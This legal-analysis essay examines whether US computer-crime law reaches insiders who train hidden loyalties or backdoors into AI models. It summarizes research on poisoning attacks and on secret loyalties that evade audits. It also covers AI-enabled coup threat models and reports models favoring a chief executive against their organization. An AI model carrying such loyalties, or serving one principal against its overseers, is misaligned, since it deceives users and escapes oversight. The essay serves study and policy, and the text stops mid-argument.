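# Does the Law Prohibit Insiders from Hiding Loyalties or Backdoors in AI Models?

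## What is a secret loyalty, and who could put one in a model?

A secret loyalty is a disposition to advance the interests of a particular actor, called the principal, that someone has deliberately trained into an AI model without telling the people who use or oversee it. A backdoor is a related concept, a hidden behavior that appears only when a particular signal or condition is present, such as a certain phrase in a user's request. Researchers have written about both mainly as security problems, which companies can reduce with access controls and audits. They are also a legal problem, because the people best placed to plant such a behavior often have permission to work on the model. An engineer who retrains a model one day as part of the job and the next day for a private purpose uses the same account and computers both times. The question is whether existing law in the United States, Britain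 and the European Union forbids the private retraining, and whether the answer changes if the chief executive ordered it.

### How a model comes to behave as it does

Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, but a large AI model learns its behavior from examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of this training. Developers first collect and filter a very large amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run the model through billions or trillions of those examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. When the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the model weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its artificial neurons and determine how it behaves.

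Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular job. In post-training, staff adapt the model by training it further on chosen examples, or by rewarding the outputs they want and penalizing the ones they don't. They typically alternate this with tests until the results satisfy them. All of this is deliberate steering, and some of it is public. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and is itself used in training. A law against training a model toward somebody's chosen ends would therefore ban post-training altogether, so any account of what is wrong with a secret loyalty has to rest mostly on concealment.

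A secret loyalty is also easier to hide in a model than in a program. If a programmer adds a line to a shopping site's code that always ranks one supplier first, colleagues can read the line, and the change log shows who added it. If the programmer instead trains a model to do the same thing, there is no such line. The tendency is stored somewhere in hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, none of which means anything by itself. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) draw the same contrast in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, writing that security tools can flag altered code, whereas corrupted training data becomes part of what the model has learned and leaves no obvious traces.

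Some checks do work, such as comparing a finished model with an approved copy to see whether someone has swapped it. This helps much less during training, because the weights change constantly and leave no stable copy to compare against. Examining a model's internals can often reveal backdoors that questioning it would miss, though Banerjee and Aarne consider this and every other defense they review significantly underdeveloped.

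### Sabotage, bias, backdoors and loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish model sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. A sabotaged model is less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, and ordinary performance tests tend to reveal this. The mildest form of subversion is systematic ideological bias, such as a consistent slant toward the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Testers can find the slant by repeatedly asking political questions, because it appears in every relevant conversation, although they may disagree about what a neutral answer would be. A backdoor is harder to find because it can stay inactive during testing. In one of their examples, a military drone works normally until it sees a certain visual marker and then fails to engage. The most extreme form they describe is the sophisticated secret loyalty, in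 which a model needs no trigger and schemes for its principal across many different situations.

Definitions of secret loyalty differ in how much a model must do to qualify. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) requires only that a model's outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and that nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is stricter, reserving the term for systems that reliably and flexibly pursue their true controllers' interests. It treats a few preselected odd behaviors as backdoors. A later post by Banerjee, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, treats secret loyalty as a matter of degree, based on how wide a range of conditions brings it out and how far the model chooses its own means of serving it.

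The wide definition is better for legal purposes. A court trying an engineer for rigging a model would care about what the engineer did and hid, and probably very little about whether the model could improvise. One reader of Banerjee's post objected that language models lack the continuity needed for the word "loyalty" to make sense. That may be right, but it would not help the engineer. On the wide definition, a single behavior can be both a backdoor and a secret loyalty. "Covert tampering" is a convenient name for deliberately giving a model a backdoor or a secret loyalty and concealing it from people entitled to know.

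The word "deliberately" matters because models can also favor someone without anyone intending it. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models from different laboratories in the role of an assistant reporting to a supervisor inside an organization. It concluded that the models acted to serve the chief executive's personal interests, even at the organization's expense, and it attributes this to the reporting relationship itself. From the outside, such a model could look much like one that an executive had rigged. Kwon and colleagues mention that xAI's Grok, a deployed model, consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The legal significance of that behavior also depends on whether anyone intended it.

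### What researchers have shown to be feasible

Simple backdoors are already practical. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a single security researcher outside DeepSeek, known as Pliny the Liberator, placed malicious text in public code repositories. They say that DeepSeek trained its R1 model on this text, and that users could then get past the model's safety restrictions. They also cite a study in which Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, so size alone does not make a model safer.

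Research on secret loyalties is at an early stage. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues judged that the deception researchers could train into models was basic and easy to discover, and that putting a secret loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed would be very difficult. About a year later, Kwon and colleagues write that researchers can already train proof-of-concept loyalties into open-weight models, which anyone can download, and that these loyalties evade black-box auditing, in which the auditor can only question the model. This makes the first judgment out of date, but it has little bearing on how hard it would be to compromise a prominent system unnoticed, because a researcher working on a downloaded model doesn't have to hide the work from colleagues.

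The systems Banerjee and Aarne considered could not yet sustain the full version of a secret loyalty, in which a model schemes for its principal for years, but they thought models might develop the necessary abilities in the near future. Banerjee is more definite in his post, where he expects secret loyalties to become a serious risk, probably within a few years, once AI systems can do AI research and so train their own successors. The simple version is enough for the legal analysis for now.

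### Who could do it

Banerjee and Aarne consider four kinds of attacker: states, insiders, terrorist groups, and AI systems that have developed goals of their own. They think states are the most likely to try, and insiders moderately likely. An insider is an employee, contractor or executive with legitimate access to the systems a company uses to train or run its model.

The categories overlap a good deal. In *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, allows for an outside power, a company employee and a misaligned AI system acting together. A foreign intelligence service can recruit an employee, and it has a reason to, because most of the data that companies use in post-training is private and outsiders generally need someone inside to reach it.

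Insiders know the internal systems and where monitoring is weak. Some might be foreign recruits, and others might act out of ideology or a personal grievance. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives because a senior leader can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review that might catch the problem. They cite Theranos, Volkswagen's emissions fraud and Enron as precedents for the harm that concentrated power without accountability can do. They also worry about junior researchers, who handle the data, the training pipeline and the weights directly and attract less attention than executives.

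Davidson and colleagues argue that the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk, because AI could remove their need for other people's cooperation. Today a chief executive who wanted a model with a secret loyalty would need skilled staff to build it, and any of them could refuse or expose the plan. If AI systems take over most of the research and obey the chief executive, that check disappears, and one compromised generation of systems could build the same loyalty into the next. They suggest that a leader might be motivated by personal aggrandizement, commitment to an ideology, or a belief that failing to take power would lead to something worse, such as a global catastrophe. They think it most plausible that such a person starts out wanting much less power. They make no claim about how common such people are, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The case for worrying about executives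 rests on their opportunity to create secret loyalties and on analogy with older corporate scandals.

The group is small. In his later post, Banerjee roughly guesses that there are about 25 high-priority principals, counting leaders of AI companies and senior officials of various governments, and between 500 and 2,000 of lower priority if one adds every technical insider with access to training infrastructure. A legal threat that these people found credible could be a strong deterrent.

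### Elements, states of mind and lawsuits

A legislature defines a crime as a list of elements, and the prosecution must prove each one beyond a reasonable doubt. Under the old English common law, burglary required breaking into and entering another person's home at night with the intent to commit a felony there. A dinner guest who steals the silver has committed theft but not burglary, because the guest was invited in. An engineer with a valid login is in a similar position.

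Most serious crimes also have a mental element, or mens rea, which may be intent, knowledge or recklessness depending on the offense. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a scrap dealer had collected and sold spent bomb casings from an Air Force practice range, and he said he believed the Air Force had abandoned them. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the trial judge had not let the jury weigh that belief. An engineer who carelessly trains an AI model on contaminated data may produce the same model as one who contaminates the data on purpose, but a prosecutor usually has a case only against the second.

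Civil law matters here as well as criminal law. In a criminal case, the government prosecutes and a court can send the defendant to prison. In a civil case, an injured party, or sometimes a government agency, sues for money or for an order to stop, and normally has to show only that its account is more likely true than not. Some statutes allow both. Civil liability is easier to establish, but it is limited as a deterrent here because no engineer could pay for the harm that a flawed model might do to millions of users.

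American courts also apply the rule of lenity, which gives the defendant the benefit of the doubt if a criminal statute remains ambiguous after ordinary interpretation. Judges disagree about how much ambiguity the rule requires. It is meant to give people fair warning of what is criminal and to leave the defining of crimes to legislatures rather than judges. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the defendant had transported an airplane across state lines knowing it was stolen. The statute covered automobiles, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails." The Supreme Court held that it did not cover airplanes, because the wording called up a picture of things that move on land. Prosecutors who wanted to apply a computer statute from the 1980s to a model's learned habits would have to expect similar arguments.

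### One hidden behavior, four versions

A hypothetical company trains a general-purpose model and sells access to households, businesses and government agencies. When a user asks for help choosing a supplier and one particular firm is among the candidates, the model recommends that firm more often than its merits justify and gives plausible-sounding reasons. On every other subject, the model performs as advertised. Nothing customers receive mentions the preference. This preference could have entered the model in four ways.

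1. The lone engineer. An engineer whose job includes post-training, and whose access is entirely valid, adds the behavior without telling anyone. The engineer owns shares in the favored firm.
2. The engineer paid by an outsider. The same engineer does the same work in return for money from the favored firm.
3. The executive's secret order. The chief executive, who has a private stake in the favored firm, tells the engineer to add the behavior and to keep it from the board and from customers. The engineer complies.
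4. The policy approved by the board. The directors vote for the preference because the company has a commercial interest in the favored firm, and they decide that customers should not know. Engineers carry it out as ordinary work.

An auditor who had only the model could not tell which of these had happened. The cases differ in who gave permission and who didn't know. The lone engineer and the paid engineer both deceive their employer, so the company is a victim and has good reason to call the police. The executive's order is less clear-cut, because a chief executive normally speaks for the company but here uses that authority against it. If the board has approved the policy, nobody has deceived the company, and only people outside it have grounds to complain.

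A skewed supplier recommendation is far less serious than a coup, and Banerjee and Aarne doubt that people who only want money would find this sort of tampering worth the effort. But it is the easier case for existing law, because courts have long experience with buyers who overpay because someone lied to them. They have much less experience with citizens whose political briefings were slightly slanted, and a law that didn't protect the overcharged buyer probably wouldn't protect those citizens either.

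Banerjee and Aarne write that for insiders "severe legal consequences provide some deterrence," meaning prosecution under espionage laws as well as civil liability. In a later post, Banerjee argues that deterrence requires both a credible chance of detection and a credible response. He expects that a researcher caught installing a loyalty will face dismissal, prosecution or exclusion from every leading AI company. The claim that the law deters insiders needs testing, and Banerjee and Aarne already qualify it in a footnote. They say the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies where foreign governments are involved. They think other cases would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main United States computer-crime statute, but to the best of their knowledge nobody has yet tested it against an employee who subverted a model through legitimate access. In all four versions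 above, the engineer has legitimate access and no foreign government is involved.

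## Does an engineer with permitted access break computer-trespass law?

Banerjee and Aarne's guess that the CFAA would probably cover a disloyal insider is natural, since retraining a model requires a computer. Congress passed the first version of the law in 1984, after several highly publicized hackings. Older laws on theft and trespass suited those cases badly because a hacker could copy data without depriving the owner of it. Two of the Act's offenses concern access to a computer and work roughly like trespass. The next section covers the separate offense of damaging a computer.

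A person commits the main access offense, § 1030(a)(2), by deliberately entering a computer "without authorization," or deliberately going beyond the permission they have, and getting information from it. The Act calls going beyond one's permission exceeding authorized access. The penalties range from a fine to ten years in prison. The fraud offense, § 1030(a)(4), requires the same kind of improper access. Under the wording in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2008), the person must also act "knowingly and with intent to defraud," and must use the access to further the fraud and obtain something of value. Both offenses cover almost any computer, including every one that connects to the internet, so they would cover a company's training cluster.

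The engineer in the running example has a valid login and therefore hasn't accessed anything "without authorization." The question is whether the engineer exceeded that authorization, which Congress defined as using permitted access "to obtain or alter information in the computer" that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter." The word "alter" seems to help a prosecutor, because model weights are information and the engineer altered them. The employer would surely add that the engineer had permission to improve the model but not to rig it. For years, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether violating that kind of limit on the purpose of access counts as exceeding authorization.

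### The sergeant and the license plate

The U.S. Supreme Court mostly settled that disagreement in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). In an FBI sting, a man offered Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, about $5,000 to look up a license plate. Van Buren searched a police database with his own credentials, though he knew from his training that his department prohibited using it for personal purposes. A jury convicted him under § 1030(a)(2), and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

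The Eleventh Circuit, one of the regional federal appeals courts, upheld the conviction. Like the First, Fifth and Seventh Circuits, it read the statute broadly, so that people could exceed their access by misusing it. The Second, Fourth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits thought the offense covered only people who obtained information that their access didn't extend to.

The Supreme Court took the narrow view by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion rests largely on the word "so." Everyone agreed that Van Buren had the right to obtain license-plate records, and the question was whether he was entitled "so to obtain" them. The government argued that "so" referred to the circumstances of the search, including any express limits on it. Barrett pointed out that, on that reading, an employee could lawfully open a folder in the morning to prepare for a meeting, then commit a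 crime by opening it again in the afternoon to help write a resume for a competitor.

Barrett answered that "so" refers back to something already stated, and the only way of obtaining information that the definition had already mentioned was using a computer one has permission to access. The test is therefore whether the person may get the information by computer. Someone who may open Folder Y commits no offense by opening it for a bad reason, but someone who has no access to Folder X commits one by opening it, even if human resources would have handed over the same records on paper.

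Barrett called this "a gates-up-or-down inquiry," in which a person either can or cannot enter a system, or a particular area within it. The approach treats outside and inside hackers alike. It also fits the law's history, since the 1984 Act expressly covered people who used their access for purposes their authorization did not extend to, and Congress removed the reference to purpose in 1986.

The majority also worried that the government's reading would make ordinary computer use a crime. Employers commonly restrict work computers to business use, so an employee who read the news at work would be committing a crime. Many websites grant access only on stated terms, so the same might be true of people who embellished a dating profile or used a pseudonym on Facebook. Liability would also depend on how a policy was worded. An officer who searched a police database for private reasons would risk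 prosecution if the department banned such searches, but not if it banned only using the results for private reasons. Barrett didn't rely on the rule of lenity, because she thought the text was clear.

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito, thought the majority misunderstood the ordinary idea of permission. A valet may take a customer's car to park it, but not for a joyride. In Thomas's view, a person is entitled to do something only when the proper grounds are in place, and Van Buren never had a law-enforcement reason for his search. Thomas read the 1986 amendment as broadening the law, like a park changing its sign from "no unleashed dogs" to "no dogs." He also gave examples of people he thought would escape liability under the majority's reading. One was a scientist with access to blueprints for atomic weapons who obtains them to help an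 unfriendly nation. Another was an employee who deletes every file on a computer minutes before resigning, and who would be immune so long as he could "obtain or alter each file in some hypothetical circumstance."

### Applying the test to the lone engineer

The lone engineer's job includes post-training, and the company's software lets the engineer's account write new weights for the model. Under the majority's test in Van Buren, the engineer does not exceed authorized access, because the engineer is entitled to alter the weights by computer, and a private motive makes no difference. The paid engineer is even closer to Van Buren, who also did what his login allowed in return for an outsider's money. The fraud offense in § 1030(a)(4) requires the same improper access, so proof that either engineer meant to cheat customers would not be enough.

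A prosecutor might reply that *Van Buren* was about obtaining information, and that permission to change something always covers only certain kinds of change. Employers do think of permission that way, but "so" in the definition modifies both "obtain" and "alter", and Justice Thomas's example of the deleted files in his dissent assumes that the majority's rule covers both. Of his examples, the departing employee is the most similar to an engineer who plants a hidden behavior, which suggests that the three dissenting justices foresaw this gap.

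The word "alter" has more effect when someone may read information but not change it. A company might let hundreds of staff copy a model's weights for experiments but let only a few replace the version that customers use. An engineer with read-only access who found a way to overwrite that version would have altered information without being entitled to. Section 1030(a)(2) also requires that the person thereby obtain information, which someone who only writes may not do, but a person who breaks into a restricted area usually reads something there.

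So the outcome depends heavily on how the company has set up its systems. Suppose one laboratory keeps all its model versions in shared storage that the whole post-training team can edit, with a written rule that nobody changes the release version without a colleague's approval. Another has the same rule, but its software blocks the change until a colleague approves it. An engineer at the first laboratory who ignores the rule has probably committed no access offense. An engineer at the second who gets around the block, perhaps by exploiting a flaw in the approval system, has a much harder time arguing that the access was permitted, even if the same model reaches customers.

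The majority had criticized the government for making liability depend on how employers phrase their policies, but its own test makes liability depend on how they configure their software. The test has some justification, because a person who has to bypass a technical barrier knows it is there. But it is a weak protection against tampering, because a careful tamperer has little reason to bypass anything. The engineer can submit training examples that look harmless, and when the reviewer approves them, the company itself has let them through. Some areas of property law support the argument that approval obtained by deception isn't real approval, but the majority declined to import common-law property principles into the definition.

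In its eighth footnote, the majority declined to decide whether only technological limits can close a gate, or whether contracts and policies can too. The law-firm commentary site JD Supra illustrated the difference with one employee who gets past a technical barrier by spoofing a colleague's credentials to reach a file, and another who opens a file on a shared drive and breaks only a handbook rule. An analysis in Lawfare, which covers national security law, found the majority's position unclear because the opinion's ninth footnote seemed to treat authentication as the deciding factor. The digital-rights group EFF called the eighth footnote "a bit odd," since most of the opinion pointed toward requiring a technological barrier.

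A commentator on the technology-policy blog Project DISCO noted that the open question of whether a policy can close a gate matters most for insiders, who agree to terms of employment that outsiders never see. A rule against adding undisclosed behaviors probably wouldn't help much against the lone engineer, because a policy could close a gate only by putting some area off limits, and this rule limits what the engineer does in an area that is open. A rule that post-training staff must never touch the release weights would be more likely to close one.

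### Borrowed passwords

In 2025 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, took up the question that the eighth footnote had left open. *NRA Group, LLC v. Nicole Durenleau* (Ambro, 2025) involved a compliance manager at a debt-collection firm, Nicole Durenleau, who was at home with COVID in January 2021. A state license needed renewing that day, and she couldn't remember the password. She needed a company laptop to log in to the firm's systems from home, and she didn't have one. She gave her login to Jamie Badaczewski, a colleague in marketing, who signed in as her, opened a spreadsheet of passwords and passed on the one she needed. The next day Badaczewski emailed the whole spreadsheet to Durenleau's personal account. Company policy forbade employees to share credentials "for any reason."

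The firm sued both women under the CFAA and lost. The court held that, "absent evidence of code-based hacking," current employees who break workplace computer-use policies are not liable under the Act. It pointed employers toward contract, negligence and fraud claims instead. In *3rd Circ. Ruling Forces a Shift in Employer CFAA Probes* (2025), lawyers at the firm Sidley read the decision as requiring employers to show that an employee breached technical barriers such as firewalls.

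The result is surprisingly lenient about passwords, given that the firm had firewalls and the women got around them. But the facts were sympathetic, and the court added in a footnote that even if Badaczewski had lacked authorization, she hadn't intentionally exceeded it, because she believed she was doing what her supervisors wanted. An engineer who borrowed a colleague's login to plant a secret loyalty couldn't make the same argument.

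Other circuits may be stricter than the Third Circuit. NRA Group's *Application for Recall and Stay of the Mandate* (2025) quotes earlier Ninth and Fourth Circuit opinions suggesting that an employee who uses someone else's login obtains information in an unauthorized manner, even if the employee's own login would have reached it. The firm also argued that the Third Circuit panel had ruled out a reading the Supreme Court deliberately left open, and that modern attacks such as phishing often involve no code-based hacking. The Third Circuit's ruling doesn't bind courts in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

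The firm's appeals failed. In October 2025, the Third Circuit's order in *NRA Group, LLC v. Nicole Durenleau* (2025) replaced the August opinion with an amended one that left the outcome unchanged, and the full court declined to rehear the case. Justice Alito refused a stay on January 28, 2026, according to the U.S. Supreme Court docket for *NRA Group, LLC, Applicant v. Nicole Durenleau, et al* (2026). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 30, according to Mealey's *High Court Denies Debt Firm's Petition In CFAA Suit Against Ex-Workers* (2026). Declining to hear a case does not decide who was right, so the question in the eighth footnote remains open nationally.

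The same lawsuit also involved conduct closer to tampering. Durenleau had been moving between 200 and 300 debt accounts a month into her own workgroup, which counted toward her bonus. She had permission to move some accounts and apparently believed that she had earned the money. The firm sued over the transfers as fraud, and Ambro treated them that way, outside the CFAA analysis. The fraud claim failed too. Still, the framing makes sense for an employee who changes records that the system lets her change, because if she did anything wrong, it was deceit.

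Two limits on the ruling help prosecutors. It protects only current employees, and Ambro distinguished an earlier case in which a contractor logged on after a client firm dismissed him and told him to stay away. An engineer who was fired and then returned through an account that nobody had closed would be in that contractor's position. Ambro also distinguished a district court case about outsiders who induced an employee to share protected information, describing them as "akin to hackers." If the favored firm paid the engineer to send it the model's weights, it might face a stronger access claim than the engineer would. In the running example, the firm pays only for a change in the model's behavior and obtains no information, so it is much less clear whether the same theory would cover it.

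### What prosecutors say they will charge

The 2014 version of the Justice Department's charging policy for these cases said that prosecution "may not be warranted" if a person had only broken the terms of an internet provider or website. In *Van Buren*, Barrett cited this wording as evidence that the worry about ordinary users was justified, because it still allowed prosecutors to charge them.

The Department issued a narrower policy in May 2022. Under it, prosecutors charge someone with exceeding authorized access only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas, the person had no permission at all to enter the area, and the person knew the facts that made the entry unauthorized. Divisions that exist only in contracts or employee policies don't count. In effect, the Department answered the question left open in the eighth footnote for its own charging decisions, in a way that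 protects the lone engineer.

A charging policy is weaker than a statute or a ruling. The Justice Department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, so the version that matters is the one in force when a case arises. A defendant can't enforce the policy in court. It also doesn't bind private companies, which can sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's civil provision if they can show damage or loss.

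### Getting past a model's own restrictions

One remaining argument is that the model's restrictions count as the gate. Suppose a company deploys an assistant that can look up customer records and trains it to show each customer only their own. A user writes a prompt that gets the assistant to hand over a stranger's file. The user had permission to talk to the assistant but not to see that file, so one could plausibly say that the user entered a closed area. The weakness in this argument is that training a model to refuse makes refusal likely but doesn't reliably block access. The company's software accepted the prompt and returned the file, so a defense lawyer would argue that the gate was up and that the model's instructions were just another rule, not a barrier.

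The argument could matter for backdoors that work like a secret password. If a hidden phrase unlocks records on a company's servers, anyone who types it may be gaining unauthorized access, including the engineer who planted it. The argument wouldn't matter for a model that people download and run on their own machines, as many do with DeepSeek's R1, because the Act protects computers and these users are using their own.

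The argument is weak against insiders. An engineer in post-training doesn't bypass the model's restrictions, because setting them is part of the job. The supplier example also involves no later trespasser, because no one types a secret phrase or sees a forbidden file. Customers ask an ordinary question, the model gives its slanted answer, and the favored firm receives more orders without ever accessing the company's computers.

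## Does a hidden behavior count as computer damage?

The CFAA's damage offense, § 1030(a)(5)(A), can apply to people who were allowed to use the computer. A person commits it by knowingly causing "the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and, as a result, intentionally causing damage without authorization to a protected computer. Authorization here means permission to cause the damage, rather than permission to enter the computer, which is what it means in the access offenses. Justice Thomas's *Van Buren* dissent describes an employee who deletes every file before resigning. That employee might not be guilty of the access offenses but would probably be guilty of the damage offense.

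A prosecutor would have little trouble proving some of the elements against the lone engineer. An engineer who uploads training examples to the company's cluster and starts a training run has transmitted information and commands. The cluster is a "protected computer," as it is for the access offenses. The engineer must also intend the damage, which is a stricter requirement, but someone who picked the examples to favor one firm intended that result.

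The remaining questions are whether the insider had permission and whether a model that still works has been damaged. Courts have dealt with permission fairly clearly, though in cases about much cruder sabotage.

### The weekend at ClickMotive

The leading case is *United States of America v. Michael Thomas* (Costa, 2017), from the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Thomas managed IT operations at ClickMotive, a software and web-hosting company, and could access any data and change any setting. The company fired his friend in the department, which upset him and left him with more work. Between a Friday evening and the following Monday morning, he "tinkered," as he put it, with the company's systems.

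He deleted 625 files of backup history and the automated commands for making future backups. He put false contact details into the paging system so that colleagues wouldn't receive alerts, and he forwarded executives' email to an outside account. He removed employees from the mailing lists that customers used to ask for help. He also changed a setting so that remote access would fail after the next reboot. He did most of this from home. On Sunday evening, he used another employee's credentials to get into the office, where he made the last change and left his resignation letter. ClickMotive spent more than $130,000 fixing the problems.

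Thomas told the FBI that he was frustrated and wanted to make his replacement's job harder. He fled to Brazil two days before the grand jury met and surrendered almost three years later. A jury convicted him in 2016. His lawyer, Tor Ekeland, wrote in *Opening Appellate Brief filed in U.S. v. Thomas* (2017), a post on a data-breach blog, that prosecutors had recommended 41 months in prison. The judge sentenced him to the four months he had already served, plus three years of supervised release and $131,391.21 in restitution.

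On appeal, Thomas argued that his job had required him to damage the system. He routinely deleted data and took machines offline, and the Act's definition of damage doesn't mention harm. He said that because he was authorized to do some damage, none of the damage he did as an employee was "without authorization." He relied on decisions about the access offenses, in which courts had said that a person acts without authorization only if they have no right to use the computer at all.

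Costa, writing for the court, agreed with the first steps of this argument but not the conclusion. The access offenses need an all-or-nothing reading of "without authorization" because Congress separately punished people who exceed the access they have. The damage offense has no such category, so the phrase has its ordinary meaning of "without permission." It applies to each act of damage, so permission to delete old files isn't permission to delete the backups.

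Congress's purpose also supported this reading. A Senate report on the 1996 amendments named "malicious insiders" as well as outside hackers among the people the offense should cover. Two related offenses punish reckless and accidental damage, but only by people who were not authorized to access the computer. Insiders are liable only if they intend the damage, and Costa thought this requirement removed most of the risk of criminalizing innocent computer use.

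Costa decided how far a general permission extends by looking to the "expected norms of intended use," a test from an earlier case. This matters for the lone engineer because an AI company may never have written a rule against planting hidden preferences. ClickMotive had no specific policy on deleting backups, and nobody offered its employee handbook at trial. The court still found the evidence overwhelming because no reasonable employee could have thought the company allowed such conduct.

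Similarly, an engineer's permission to adjust a model's weights wouldn't cover every adjustment. The court treated Thomas's falsified paging contacts, which kept colleagues from noticing, as evidence that he had no permission, and a jury could draw the same inference if an engineer hid the purpose of the training examples. But the engineer would have a better defense than Thomas because post-training involves many judgment calls. The engineer could claim to have honestly thought the favored firm was the best choice, though the shares would make that harder to believe.

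*Van Buren* came four years after *Thomas*, but it interpreted the phrase "exceeds authorized access," which the damage offense doesn't contain. In *Thomas*, Judge Costa had already distinguished the access cases that the Supreme Court later found persuasive.

### Logic bombs

Prosecutors have used the damage offense and its predecessors against insiders since the 1990s, mostly for logic bombs, hidden code that runs on a certain date or when some condition is met. A backdoor in a model has a similar structure.

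Timothy Lloyd designed and ran the computer network at Omega Engineering, a manufacturer of measuring instruments. Omega fired him in July 1996, and about three weeks later a few lines of code deleted more than 1,000 of the programs that ran its factory. A jury convicted him of computer sabotage in 2000. The trial judge threw out the verdict because a juror had heard news reports about an unrelated computer virus, but the Third Circuit restored it in 2001. Lloyd was sentenced to 41 months in prison and ordered to pay about $2 million.

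Roger Duronio, a systems administrator at UBS PaineWebber, was angry about his bonus and quit in February 2002. In early March his code began deleting files on more than 1,000 of the brokerage's computers. Repairs cost more than $3 million. Like the lone engineer, he had a financial stake in the result, because he had bought put options that would pay out if the parent company's share price fell. In 2006 a jury convicted him of computer sabotage and securities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison.

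The Act punishes attempts, so an AI company that caught a planted behavior before release could still have a crime to report. Rajendrasinh Makwana, a contract engineer at the mortgage finance company Fannie Mae, planted a script on the day the company ended his contract in October 2008. The script would have wiped data across the company's network the following January, but another engineer found it within days and it never ran. A jury still convicted Makwana of computer intrusion in 2010, and he received a 41-month prison sentence.

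The most recent of these cases is that of Davis Lu, a software developer who worked for an Ohio company from 2007 to 2019. The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025), citing Cleveland.com, identified his employer as the power-management company Eaton. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*, Lu began sabotaging the company's systems after a 2018 reorganization reduced his responsibilities and access. He wrote endless loops that crashed servers and deleted colleagues' profile files. He also wrote a kill switch, named "IsDLEnabledinAD" for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory," that would lock everyone out if the company disabled his account. It activated in September 2019, when the company put him on leave, and affected thousands of users around the world.

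A jury convicted Lu in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers. In August the judge sentenced him to four years in prison and three years of supervised release. His lawyer said after the verdict that Lu would appeal, but no appeals court appears to have ruled on the case.

In all of these cases, it was hard to argue that the employer had permitted the act. It is even harder when the attacker no longer works there. In *USA v. Ibrahimshah Shahulhameed* (Boggs, 2015), for example, the Sixth Circuit upheld the conviction of a contractor who attacked Toyota's servers after losing his position.

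### The contractor who wrote his own faults

David Tinley's case is closer to that of an engineer who builds a hidden preference into a model. Siemens hired Tinley as a contractor in Pennsylvania to write spreadsheets for managing orders. He put logic bombs in them that made them malfunction after certain dates. For about two years Siemens, unaware of the cause, kept calling him back to repair them. The scheme came out when he was away and had to give Siemens staff the password to the spreadsheets so they could deal with an urgent order. He pleaded guilty in 2019 to one count of intentional damage to a protected computer, and the judge sentenced him to six months in prison, two years of supervised release and a $7,500 fine.

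Thomas and Lu broke systems that had been working. Tinley hid faults in spreadsheets that Siemens was paying him to create, so he could have argued that he had authority over what went into them and that Siemens had accepted them. On that view, he had sold defective work, which is normally a matter for a contract claim. Because he pleaded guilty, no court ruled on this argument, and his case isn't a precedent on it.

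The reasoning in *Thomas* suggests that Tinley would have lost. Siemens gave him permission to write formulas and macros, and no customer would knowingly let a contractor make them fail on a schedule. The same reasoning would apply to an engineer who was in charge of a model's training from the start. But Tinley's spreadsheets did stop working, and a court that accepted his guilt might still hesitate to find damage in a product that never fails.

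### When disloyalty ends permission

Another line of reasoning would make the engineer much easier to prosecute. In *International Airport Centers v. Citrin* (2006), the Seventh Circuit considered a civil suit against Jacob Citrin, whose employer had lent him a laptop for finding real estate to buy. Citrin decided to go into business for himself, in breach of his contract. Before returning the laptop, he loaded a secure-erasure program onto it and destroyed the company's data, including files that would have revealed his misconduct.

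Judge Richard Posner held that loading the program was a "transmission," whether it came over the internet or from a disk, though he doubted that pressing the delete key would count as one. He also held that Citrin's breach of his duty of loyalty had ended his role as the company's agent, and with it his authority to use the laptop. Citrin pointed out that his contract allowed him to "return or destroy" data when he left. Posner thought it unlikely that the company had meant to let him destroy files it had no copies of and would have wanted.

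Under *Thomas*, courts assess permission one act at a time, whereas under *Citrin* a disloyal employee loses it altogether. If *Citrin* applied, the lone engineer would become a trespasser as soon as they decided to cheat the company. Both kinds of CFAA offense could then apply, and the engineer could be liable even for reckless damage. But nobody else would know that the permission had lapsed, and an employee with divided motives might not know either.

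The Ninth Circuit rejected this reasoning in 2009, and in *Van Buren* the Supreme Court has since rejected the Seventh Circuit's broad reading of what it means to exceed authorized access. The Court did not mention loyalty, but under its "gates-up-or-down" test it is hard to see how an employee could lose authorization by privately becoming disloyal. Prosecutors would now be much safer relying on *Thomas*.

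### Damage to the developer's computers

The lone engineer therefore probably lacked permission, but damage is harder to prove. The rigged model works as well as before except when it recommends a supplier. The Act defines damage as any impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information. Nothing has become unavailable, so the case depends on whether the change impaired "integrity," which the Act doesn't define.

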